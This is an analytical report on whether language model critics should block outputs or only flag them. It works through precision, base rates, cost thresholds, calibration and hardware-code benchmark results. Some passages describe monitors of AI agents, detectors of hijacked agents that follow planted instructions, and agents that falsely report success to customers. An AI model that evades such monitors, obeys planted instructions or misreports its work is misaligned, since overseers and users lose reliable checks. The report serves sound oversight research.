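# Can language model critics block faulty outputs, or only flag them for checking?

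## What is a language model critic, and what can its verdict be used for?

A language model critic is a language model that judges whether a piece of work contains errors. The work may be code, a solution to a maths problem, a summary, or a command that a software agent is about to run. The model or person that produced the work is called the generator. Researchers also call critics "verifiers", "judges" or "reviewers", with much the same meaning.

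In an example from OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens a file only if the file is inside the directory "/safedir". Its function checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT, a second model that OpenAI had trained to criticise code, correctly flagged that line as insecure because files in a directory with a similar name would also pass the check. For example, the path "/safedir_old/notes.txt" begins with "/safedir", but the file is outside that directory.

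*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) describes an outwardly similar case. A critic declared a correct hardware module buggy and gave a technical reason. The critic had misapplied a rule about bit widths in Verilog, a language engineers use to describe digital circuits.

Someone who receives a critic's verdict on code can throw the code away, ask for a new version, run tests, read the code themselves, or merge it and keep the comment in mind. The sensible choice depends on how often the critic flags correct code and how often it misses faults.

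### Origins

In 2021, language models often made one mistake in a chain of arithmetic and never recovered from it. To address this, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a second model as a verifier. A generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the verifier was trained to predict whether each solution's final answer was right. For each new problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. On grade-school word problems, this helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. With the smaller verifier, however, results got worse beyond about 400 candidates per problem, which suggests that the search had begun to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

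In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques of summaries and showed the critiques to people looking for flaws. With this help, people found about 50% more flaws. The critic left the judgement to a person, unlike the 2021 verifier, which picked an answer without human review.

### Kinds of critic

Critics differ in how separate they are from the generator. In self-critique, the generator judges its own work. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an extreme form of this in the agent frameworks that dominate current deployments, where a step ends when the agent reports that it has finished.

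A more deliberate form asks the model to review its answer in the same conversation, with its earlier reasoning still in view. A user can also open a fresh session and give the same model only the finished work. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) compared four conditions on 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors: a review in the same session, a second review in the same session, a review by a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) with knowledge of the context, and a review in a fresh session. The reason for using a fresh session is that a model that can see its earlier reasoning may keep arguing for the same answer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes reviewing in a fresh context from simply reviewing again, and compares both with review by a different model.

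A model usually needs no special training to check another model's output. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave each of five general-purpose models a requirement and a Python function, and asked whether the function met the requirement. Other critics are trained to judge. OpenAI's code reviewer, described by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, was trained specifically for review but is the same underlying model that writes the code. A critic with a separate role may therefore still miss the same errors as the writer. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish structural independence, where the worker cannot alter the checker, from statistical independence, where the two do not tend to fail on the same items, and their proofs cover only structural independence.

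Some critics have tools. Many early code reviewers received only the changed lines. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it execute code, and found that it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. A critic that runs code comes close to an external check (a test suite, simulation or proof checker), whose result does not depend on a language model's opinion. It is still not an external check, because the model chooses what to run and how to interpret the result.

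Designers may also withhold information from the critic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a critic that receives the user's messages and the coding agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. The engineers removed the explanations so that the agent could not sway the verdict with a persuasive justification.

### What a critic returns

A critic's simplest output is a yes or a no. Many critics now write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied this format on maths, knowledge and reasoning problems. Mahmud's hardware critics could answer "correct", "buggy" or "abstain", and had to state their confidence and give a short reason.

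A score carries more information than a verdict. Saunders and colleagues read one off the model's own probabilities for the two possible answers to the question whether a text contains flaws:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}] + \Pr[\text{No}]}$$

Anyone can turn such a score into a verdict by choosing a cut-off, say 0.5, and can change the cut-off later. A score also lets people rank items from most to least suspect, while a yes-or-no verdict only sorts them into two groups.

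The third form is a written critique that points to the error. It is the most useful form for a person who has to fix something, but the explanation can be wrong when the verdict is right, or right when the verdict is wrong. In one of Mahmud's tests, a model labelled a module correct, then worked through the logic in its explanation and concluded that the module was buggy. A correct verdict with a wrong explanation is harder to notice. Mahmud audited the explanations behind 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts and found that 94% named the real defect. The weakest critic, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled 74% of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explained the defect in only 41% of them, so a person who trusted its explanations would often have looked in the wrong place.

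A verdict can also be a comparison. The survey *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* distinguishes judging a single response from choosing the better of two and from comparing a response with a reference answer. Comparison suits matters of taste, such as tone, but is little help to someone who has one piece of code and no correct version of it. This report is therefore about critics that judge one item at a time.

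### What people do with the verdict

The strictest use of a critic's verdict is to block outputs. The critic then acts as a gate. An output goes out, or a command runs, only if the critic passes it, and nobody else checks it. The critic in Claude Code's auto mode works this way. It checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, before they run, in place of the user who would otherwise click "approve". *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gate in OpenAI's Codex, where a separate agent approves or denies actions that would reach outside the coding agent's closed environment.

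A system that blocks an output can send the work back for another attempt. In auto mode, the coding agent receives the denial with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to the user. Anthropic notes that retrying makes false alarms tolerable, since each one usually leads to a single retry. But Bhardwaj and colleagues observe that the chance of a wrong acceptance compounds over repeated attempts at the same gate. If a critic misses 10% of faulty outputs, its misses are independent, and a generator submits five faulty attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%.

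A third use is triage, in which the critic only determines which items a person or an external check examines, and in what order. Mahmud tried a version with two critics, accepted their verdict when they agreed, and simulated the nine modules out of 228 on which they disagreed.

Real systems often mix blocking with triage. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that puts some code changes through safety checks, a risk score and a language model reviewer. A change that passes all three lands after a delay, and a change that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer. The critic's objection therefore takes some human time, while its approval can mean that no human reviews the change. For human-written changes, the default risk threshold lets only the lowest-risk 5% qualify to skip human review.

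The mildest use of a critic's verdict is as advice. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service that comments on pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting a merge. It marks each finding as important, minor or already present in the old code, and it never approves or blocks the change. A person remains responsible for all of the work, including the parts the critic didn't comment on. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, and the advice would then act as a gate without anyone having decided that it should.

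Sometimes a critic's role can be changed through configuration. By default, according to GitHub's documentation, its Copilot reviewer leaves a comment that does not count toward the approvals a change needs. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let its approval count, and to restrict this to chosen files, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Anthropic also gives instructions for teams that want to make merging depend on the number of important findings. The critic may be identical before and after such a change, but its mistakes have different consequences.

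The effect of a critic's verdict also depends on whether it is added to a fixed test or replaces it. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a rule under which work passes only if both a fixed test and a critic accept it. Whatever the test rejects stays rejected, so adding the critic cannot let more faulty work through, and the only new errors it can introduce are rejections of correct work. A critic that replaces the test could accept faulty work that the test would have rejected.

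### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A yes-or-no critic can be right or wrong about both faulty and sound outputs. For example, a hypothetical critic checks 100 outputs, 20 of which are faulty, with the following results.

| | Critic flags it | Critic passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all outputs that are faulty before checking, here 20%. Recall is the share of faulty outputs that the critic flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The miss rate is the share of faulty outputs that it doesn't flag, 4 of 20, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the critic flags, 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are faulty, 16 of 24, or about 67%.

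Precision matters to someone who works through the flagged items, because one in three of them is a false alarm that wastes their time. Someone who relies on the passed items gets 4 faulty ones among 76, about 5%, with no signal as to which they are. Overall accuracy does not show either problem. This critic is right on 88 items out of 100, but a critic that passed everything would be right on 80 and catch no faults. The LLM-evaluator survey prefers separate rates to correlation scores for a similar reason. Its examples include an early ChatGPT model that recognised more than 95% of the summaries that were faithful to their source but caught only 30 to 60% of the unfaithful ones.

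Precision also depends on the base rate, even when the critic does not change. With base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

If the same invented critic reviewed 1,000 outputs of which only 10 were faulty, it would catch 8 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 67% to about 7%. This matters when interpreting benchmarks, because many contain equal numbers of faulty and correct items. On Mahmud's benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash caught all 114 buggy modules and rejected 15 of the 114 correct ones, for a precision of 88%. If the same rates held in a workplace where 5% of modules were buggy, precision would be about 29%.

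### Two meanings of "false positive"

The published numbers are easy to misread because researchers define "positive" differently. Some treat a faulty item as the positive case, as a doctor does with a disease, so a "false positive" is a correct item that the critic calls faulty. Others treat a correct item as the positive case, and then a "false positive" is a faulty item that the critic accepts.

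| Source | The "positive" case | What a "false positive" is | Plain name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmud | buggy module | correct module rejected | false alarm |
| Anthropic, auto mode | dangerous action | harmless action blocked | false alarm |
| Jin and Chen | correct function | buggy function accepted | miss |
| Zhou and colleagues | correct answer | wrong answer accepted | miss |
| Cobbe and colleagues | correct final answer | right answer from flawed reasoning | error in the labels |

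This confusion can reverse a conclusion. Jin and Chen report a false positive rate of 3.7% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a set of short Python problems with their simplest prompt. They mean that the model passed 3.7% of the buggy functions. Under Mahmud's convention, the same figure would mean that it rejected only 3.7% of the correct functions, when it actually rejected 35.9%. From here on, a miss is faulty work that the critic passed and a false alarm is correct work that it flagged, whatever terms the original papers use.

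Companies already use critics to block outputs, to sort them and to give advice on them, often with the same kinds of model in each role. Whether each use is justified depends on how often critics pass faulty outputs and reject sound ones, how common faulty outputs are, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Which of these uses does the measured reliability of critics support?

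## How accurate must a critic be to block outputs, and how accurate to order a queue?

Suppose a critic checks 10,000 outputs, of which 5% are faulty. Its recall is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 10%.

| | Critic flags it | Critic passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Correct | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,400 flagged outputs, 450 are faulty, so precision is 32%. Of the 8,600 passed outputs, 50 are faulty, or 0.6%.

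If this critic blocks outputs, it stops 450 faulty ones but also discards 950 correct ones, a tenth of all the correct work. If it only flags them, a reviewer who recognises every error can find 90% of the errors by reading 14% of the outputs. The reviewer spends time on the 950 false alarms, but those outputs are kept. Moving a critic from blocking to triage therefore reduces the harm from false alarms, but the 50 errors it misses still go out unless someone also reads some of the outputs it passed.

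### How the base rate changes both piles

The precision formula given earlier is Bayes' rule applied to the flagged pile. With base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the same rule gives the share of errors left in the passed pile:

$$\text{share faulty among passed} = \frac{b(1-r)}{b(1-r) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

The arithmetic is easier with odds. Before any checking, the odds that an output is faulty are 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by $r/f$, here 9, which gives 9 to 19, or a 32% chance of a fault. A pass multiplies them by $(1-r)/(1-f)$, here one ninth, which gives 1 to 171, or a 0.6% chance. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) also describes gates as multipliers on the odds that accepted work is correct.

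As faults become rarer, a critic's approvals become more reliable and its flags less reliable. If a critic catches 90% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, then in a batch of 10,000 outputs with 1% faulty, it catches 90 of the 100 faults and raises 990 false alarms. Only about 8% of its flags are correct. Of the 8,920 outputs it passes, 10 are faulty, or about 0.1%.

The odds form also shows how good a critic must be to reach a chosen precision $P$:

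$$\frac{r}{f} \ge \frac{P}{1-P}\cdot\frac{1-b}{b}$$

For nine in ten blocked outputs to be faulty, a critic's recall must be at least 171 times its false-alarm rate at a 5% base rate of faults, and 891 times at a 1% base rate. At 90% recall, the false-alarm rate must therefore stay below about 0.5% at the 5% base rate and 0.1% at the 1% base rate. For half the items in a queue to be faulty, the limits at the same recall are 4.7% and 0.9%, and many queues are worth reading at a much lower precision than that.

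Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Yet attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets in eleven evaluations that Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki audited in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026). The evaluations tested detectors for misbehaving agents or hijacked ones, which follow instructions that an attacker planted in material they read. Successful attacks are probably far rarer in ordinary use, so precision would be lower there.

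Some conferences, for example, have begun to screen papers for references invented by language models. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether twelve language models, all since superseded, could tell if bibliography entries were genuine. The table applies three of the paper's results to 10,000 references, 2% of them faulty.

| Critic | Recall | False-alarm rate | Faulty references caught (of 200) | Correct references flagged (of 9,800) | Precision |
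|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 95 | 490 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 181 | 1,509 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 182 | 6,880 | 3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best precision of the models tested, but it missed more than half of the faulty references. If it blocked references on its own, it would still reject five correct ones for each faulty one. Kim and colleagues conclude that every flag needs human review, partly because flagging a reference means accusing a named author. They favour a low false-alarm rate where reviewers' time is scarce, and high recall where a fabricated reference in print would be far worse than extra checking.

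The 2% base rate is an estimate, because published audits count affected papers rather than references. A different base rate would change every precision in the table but not the order of the critics, which depends only on $r/f$. Opus 4.7's precision would be 3% if one reference in 200 were faulty, and 72% if three in ten were.

The false-alarm rate can also depend on the kind of correct work the critic sees. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, one simple trained detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of deliberately difficult harmless ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 12% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 4% if they were all difficult. A team whose correct work often looks unusual should expect more false alarms than a benchmark of typical work suggests.

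### Three options and their costs

Whether 32% precision is good enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that an output is faulty, $c_m$ the cost of a missed error, $c_b$ the cost of blocking correct work, and $c_r$ the cost of a review. Assume for now that reviewers are always right, and that passing correct work or blocking faulty work costs nothing. The expected costs are then

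$$\text{pass: } p\,c_m \qquad \text{block: } (1-p)\,c_b \qquad \text{review: } c_r$$

Passing has a lower expected loss than reviewing when $p\,c_m < c_r$, or when $p$ is below $c_r/c_m$. Blocking has a lower expected loss than reviewing when $(1-p)\,c_b < c_r$, or when $p$ is above $1 - c_r/c_b$. Between these thresholds, reviewing has the lowest expected loss.

Suppose a review costs 1, blocking correct work costs 5 and missing an error costs 50. An output should then pass if its chance of being faulty is below 2%, be blocked if that chance is above 80%, and otherwise go to a human reviewer. In the example with 5% faulty outputs, flagged items have a 32% chance of being faulty and passed items a 0.6% chance, so the cheapest policy is to review what the critic flags and release what it passes. Blocking flagged items without review would be justified only if more than 80% of them were faulty,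 which at 90% recall requires a false-alarm rate below 1.2%.

The total costs for 10,000 outputs are as follows.

| Policy | Cost with 5% faulty | Cost with 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Block what the critic flags | 7,250 | 5,450 |
| Review what the critic flags | 3,900 | 1,580 |

When 1% of outputs are faulty, the gate costs more than having no critic. It prevents 90 errors that would have cost 4,500, but blocks 990 correct outputs at a cost of 4,950.

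The costs matter as much as the critic's accuracy. If a missed error cost 500 instead of 50, the threshold for passing would fall to 0.2%. At the 5% base rate and 90% recall, 0.6% of the outputs the critic passes would be faulty, so people would have to read everything, though the critic could still decide what they read first. The cost of a block can vary just as much. When an agent can try again after a block, $c_b$ may be small, and blocking makes sense at a much lower precision.

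Of the three costs, review is usually the easiest to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a similar rule in content moderation to decide whether to trust a model's label or send it to a person, multiplies reviewers' time by their hourly pay. The cost of a missed error can be much harder to estimate, and the threshold for passing an output depends directly on it.

### Origins and variants of the rule

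Researchers in pattern recognition call the middle option a "reject option", where rejecting an item means leaving it unclassified and passing it on for further examination, not blocking it. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the best rule for rejecting and the relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If either kind of error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of $c$, the machine should decline to classify whenever $p$ lies between $c$ and $1-c$, or between 0.2 and 0.8 when $c = 0.2$. The three-way rule above is the same idea with unequal penalties for the two errors.

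The middle band disappears if reviews cost too much. With the costs of 5 and 50 used above, the limit is about 4.5 per review. Beyond that, the best policy is to block every output with more than a 9% chance of being faulty and pass the rest. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, derived the corresponding condition for classifiers with two possible answers and tried it on a diabetes dataset with seven sets of costs. Sending patients for a further test was worthwhile in only three of the seven, where errors cost most relative to the test. Across those three, the costs of both errors rose fourfold, and the band for further testing widened from scores of 0.20–0.25 to 0.10–0.90. At the highest costs, the rule withheld a diagnosis from 70% of the diabetic patients and 57% of the healthy ones.

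In some work, the serious mistake is to reject a good output. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) considers open-ended scientific problems, where valid solutions may be rare among a model's many attempts and experts can read only some of them. It proposes capping the share of valid solutions that the critic rejects, then removing as many invalid ones as that cap allows and having experts read the rest. Precision, the share of rejections that are correct, would be a poor guide here. If 99% of 10,000 candidates were invalid, a critic that rejected 90% of the invalid ones and 10% of the valid ones would reject 8,920 in total. About 99.9% of those rejections would be correct, but the critic would have discarded 10 of the 100 valid solutions.

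### When reviewers make mistakes

Suppose reviewers catch only a share $q$ of the faulty items they read, though they never reject correct work. The expected cost of a review becomes $c_r + p(1-q)\,c_m$, and review is the cheapest option when

$$\frac{c_r}{q\,c_m} < p < \frac{c_b - c_r}{c_b + (1-q)\,c_m}$$

With the same costs of 1, 5 and 50 and a reviewer who catches 80% of faults, the lower threshold rises only from 0.02 to 0.025, but the upper one falls from 0.8 to 0.27. When most items are faulty, a reviewer who misses one fault in five will release many high-cost errors, so blocking every item has a lower total cost.

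This reverses the earlier result for the 5% base rate, where flagged items have a 32% chance of being faulty, because that is now above the threshold for blocking. Reviewing them would cost 8,400 in total, against 7,250 for the gate. At the 1% base rate, flagged items have an 8% chance of being faulty, and review remains much cheaper, at 2,480 against 5,450. If reviewers also rejected 10% of the correct work they read, the range of fault probabilities that justifies review would shrink further, to between 0.04 and 0.24. With these costs, a reviewer who never rejects correct work but catches fewer than 22% of faults isn't worth consulting at any probability.

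A critic that raises many false alarms can therefore be the right choice for blocking outputs if the people who would otherwise check its flags are unreliable and wrongly blocking an output does little harm.

### Ranking and calibration

A reviewer with time for 100 items needs to know which 100 are most suspect. A critic that scores three items at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 puts them in the same order as one that scores them at 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01. But a rule that blocks items scoring above 0.8 would stop one item in the first case and none in the second. To use that rule, people need calibrated scores, meaning that about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are faulty.

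Researchers often measure ranking with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the critic scores a randomly chosen faulty item as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. A critic that guesses gets 0.5, and one that never misorders a pair gets 1. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which uses AUROC for errors in agents' tool calls, points out that it does not depend on the base rate. This makes it useful for comparing critics across datasets, but it also means that precision can't be determined from AUROC alone.

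A model can rank well and still be badly calibrated. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), one English-language model's confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.88, but differed from its actual accuracy by 23 percentage points on average. Rescaling the confidence with a single fitted number cut the gap to 2 points. A small average gap can still hide large errors on some kinds of question. In Portuguese, another version of the model had an average gap of 4.5 points overall but 31 points on questions about dates and times. A blocking threshold that suited the full set of questions would have made the wrong trade-off on those about dates and times.

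DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied the effect of such errors when a model must act on its own prediction or hand the case to a person. They proved that if a model uses the cost-optimal threshold but its probability estimates have a constant bias, the expected cost rises with the size of the bias. They then used how often eight models handed cases over to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini appeared well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions its estimate ranged from 38 points too low on loan applications to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

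Critics' scores can also be unreliable for ranking. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, report that when a judge returns its verdict in a structured format, the probability it assigns to the verdict tends to exceed 0.999, so the scores differ too little to sort by. On three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, those probabilities predicted whether a verdict was right with an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from chance. Wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones, so a queue that put the least confident verdicts first would have tended to put them after the right ones.

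*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of each threshold an item's probability falls, so blocking does not require an exact probability for every item. If the threshold is 0.8, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. An error that moves an item across the threshold changes the decision, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong.

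### What AUROC leaves out

Two critics with the same AUROC can suit opposite uses. Suppose two critics each score 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are faulty. Critic A scores 80% of the faulty outputs above every correct one, but cannot distinguish the remaining 20% from correct outputs. Critic B scores 80% of the correct outputs below every faulty one, but cannot distinguish the remaining 20% from faulty outputs. Both critics have an AUROC of $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$.

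| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate | 80% | 5% |
| Precision at a 1% false-alarm rate | 81% | 21% |
| Errors found in the 1,400 most suspect items | 410 | 292 |
| Errors found in the 2,400 most suspect items | 421 | 500 |

Critic A could be used to block outputs, because it can stop 400 faulty ones before it blocks a correct one. Critic B would be nearly useless for blocking, since it catches only 25 errors at a 1% false-alarm rate. But a team with time to read 2,400 items would do better with Critic B, because the 7,600 items left unread would contain no errors, compared with 79 under Critic A. The AUROC averages over all cut-offs, including many that nobody would use.

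Real monitors with similar AUROCs can also differ in precision. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. They ran it with two models on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Under the prompt's own rule for raising an alert, the Llama monitor caught 90% of hijacked sessions and flagged 17% of harmless ones, while the Sonnet monitor caught 88% and flagged 4%. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, precision would be 10% for the Llama monitor and 32% for the Sonnet monitor. Part of the difference comes from each model's threshold for raising an alert, which does not affect the AUROC. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) reports that some detectors of machine-written text also have similar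 AUROCs but perform differently at low false-alarm rates.

### A tested cut-off

A team can use a critic to block outputs without calibrated probabilities if it knows the critic's recall and false-alarm rate at one fixed cut-off. With an estimate of the base rate of faults, the team can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the chance of a fault in a blocked output and in a passed one. Tortorella chose thresholds this way, using error rates measured on held-out cases, but those rates may not hold elsewhere.

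The Sonnet monitor flagged 4% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo, but 31% on a second benchmark of synthetic sessions. If 2% of the sessions on that second benchmark were attacks, 5% of the sessions it flagged would be attacks. A critic's false-alarm rate can also change over time. When Kim and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026, it flagged 7% of the correct references. When they tested the model again in September, under the same name and through the same outside provider, it flagged 15%. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved models' false-alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points.

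The miss rate is harder to measure because it depends on which errors are in the test. Han argues that the test must use the generator's own errors, since a critic can be excellent on random errors and still miss the kinds that generator tends to make. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a large gap of this kind, although they tested fixed programs rather than language model critics. After repairs, their checks missed none of 209 planted faults. They then froze the checks and planted new types of fault, and the checks missed 23.3% of them. The earlier score was perfect partly because the same faults had guided the repairs. Some statistical methods can guarantee an error rate, but only under assumptions about how closely future outputs resemble the tested ones.

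### What a limited review budget leaves unread

If reviewers have time for only 300 of the 1,400 flagged outputs and pick them at random, they will find about 96 of the 500 errors. Ranking the outputs by the critic's score instead of relying on its verdict can help. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared scores with verdicts on solutions to school maths problems. With the Qwen2.5 model, the verdict alone gave an AUROC of 0.58, while the probability it assigned to "yes" gave 0.87.

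If a queue contains 500 errors and reviewers can read only 300 outputs, at least 200 errors go unread, even with a perfect ranking. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked for customer-service agents that falsely reported success, for example by promising a refund that the database did not show. Reading the most suspect 10% of conversations found 13% of the false reports when the best language model judge ranked them, and 72% when a simple classifier based on word frequencies did. This gap overstates the judge's disadvantage. The published precision figures imply that false reports made up about 45% of the judge's test set and 7% of the classifier's, so even a perfect judge could have found only about 22% of them in a tenth of the conversations. The judge was still weak, with an AUROC of 0.64 against 0.83 for the classifier on unfamiliar tasks.

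The classifier's ranking also left 28% of the false reports unread at a 10% budget and 11% at a 20% budget. If unread conversations count as resolved, the classifier has in effect passed them, as a gate would. Reviewers can look for such misses by reading a random sample of low-ranked items, but the sample must be large. In the example with 8,600 passed outputs and 50 remaining errors, a sample of 200 would contain about one error.

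## How often do critics miss errors or reject correct work?

The hypothetical critic in the last section missed 10% of faulty outputs and flagged 10% of correct ones. Real critics rarely have such balanced error rates. Many critics that review code miss almost no bugs but reject a large share of correct code. Some that review research papers miss most of the errors.

### Hardware code

Mahmud measured both kinds of mistake on a benchmark of 114 pairs of Verilog modules, each module 6 to 134 lines long. Both modules in a pair were written to the same specification, but one passes a simulation test and the other fails it. In 97 pairs, a language model introduced the bug while trying to write the module. In the other 17, engineers inserted it by hand. The critic saw the specification and one module, and had no tools.

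| Critic | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Pairs with both modules judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, extended thinking | 2.6% | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 93.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 86.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% | 84.2% |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 15.8% | 82.5% |
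| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 40.4% |

Eleven of the twelve critics each missed at most four of the 114 bugs (3.5%). False-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. Together, the twelve critics rejected 325 correct modules and passed 59 buggy ones. Llama 3.3 70B passed 30 of those 59.

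A low miss rate is weak evidence of skill, because a critic that rejects nearly everything also catches nearly every bug. GPT-4.1 rejected 98% of the buggy modules and 59% of the correct ones, so a rejection from it multiplies the odds of a bug by 1.7, compared with 55 for Claude Haiku 5.5 without extended thinking. If 5% of a team's modules were buggy, 8% of the modules GPT-4.1 rejected would be buggy, compared with 74% of those Haiku rejected.

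Even 74% falls short of the 80% that the last section's example required for blocking without review. The 74% is also uncertain because it depends on only two false alarms in 114 modules. The data would also fit a false-alarm rate of 6%, which would lower precision to about 45%. The modules may also be easier for critics than a team's own work. Most come from a public benchmark whose correct solutions may be in the models' training data. The critics did better on these than on the newer modules with hand-made bugs, though the newer modules were also longer.

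Mahmud read the false alarms and found three recurring causes. Critics misapplied the rules of the language, as in the bit-width example. They applied requirements for timing, resets or coding conventions that were not in the specification. They also flagged legal constructs from SystemVerilog, a newer version of the language. Of GPT-4.1 mini's 61 false alarms, 27 came from misreading technical details such as bit widths and state encodings, 22 from supposed timing or reset requirements, and 9 from flagging legal or harmless constructs. In the remaining three, the model's explanation contradicted its verdict.

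### Reasoning before the verdict

By default, Mahmud's critics gave their verdict before their reason. In a second test, they had to trace the module's logic step by step before deciding, which changed both error rates.

| Critic | False alarms, verdict first | False alarms, reason first | Misses, verdict first | Misses, reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 19.3% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
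| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% | 18.4% | 2.6% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 15.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 19.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Accuracy rose by 11 to 16 percentage points for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4, but the two GPT models also missed more bugs. GPT-4.1 mini passed 16 buggy modules instead of 3. If 5% of modules were buggy, it would avoid about 58 false alarms for each additional bug it missed. That is a good trade unless a missed bug does more than 58 times as much harm as a false alarm. Models that already reasoned at length changed little.

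Mahmud then tested the order of reason and verdict separately from the tracing instruction, on the three models that had gained most. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the models to trace the logic but still give the verdict first tripled output length and lowered accuracy by 1 point. Reasoning written after the verdict comes too late to change it. Making both changes together raised accuracy by 13 points.

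Asking the same critic several times did not help. Mahmud asked each of three models about every module five times, with some randomness, and took the majority answer. Accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points, because all five answers matched on 93% to 94% of modules. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer all five times on 212 of the 228 modules, and was wrong on 28 of those (13%). A team that treated five matching answers as confirmation would have accepted most of that model's mistakes.

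### Right verdict, wrong reason

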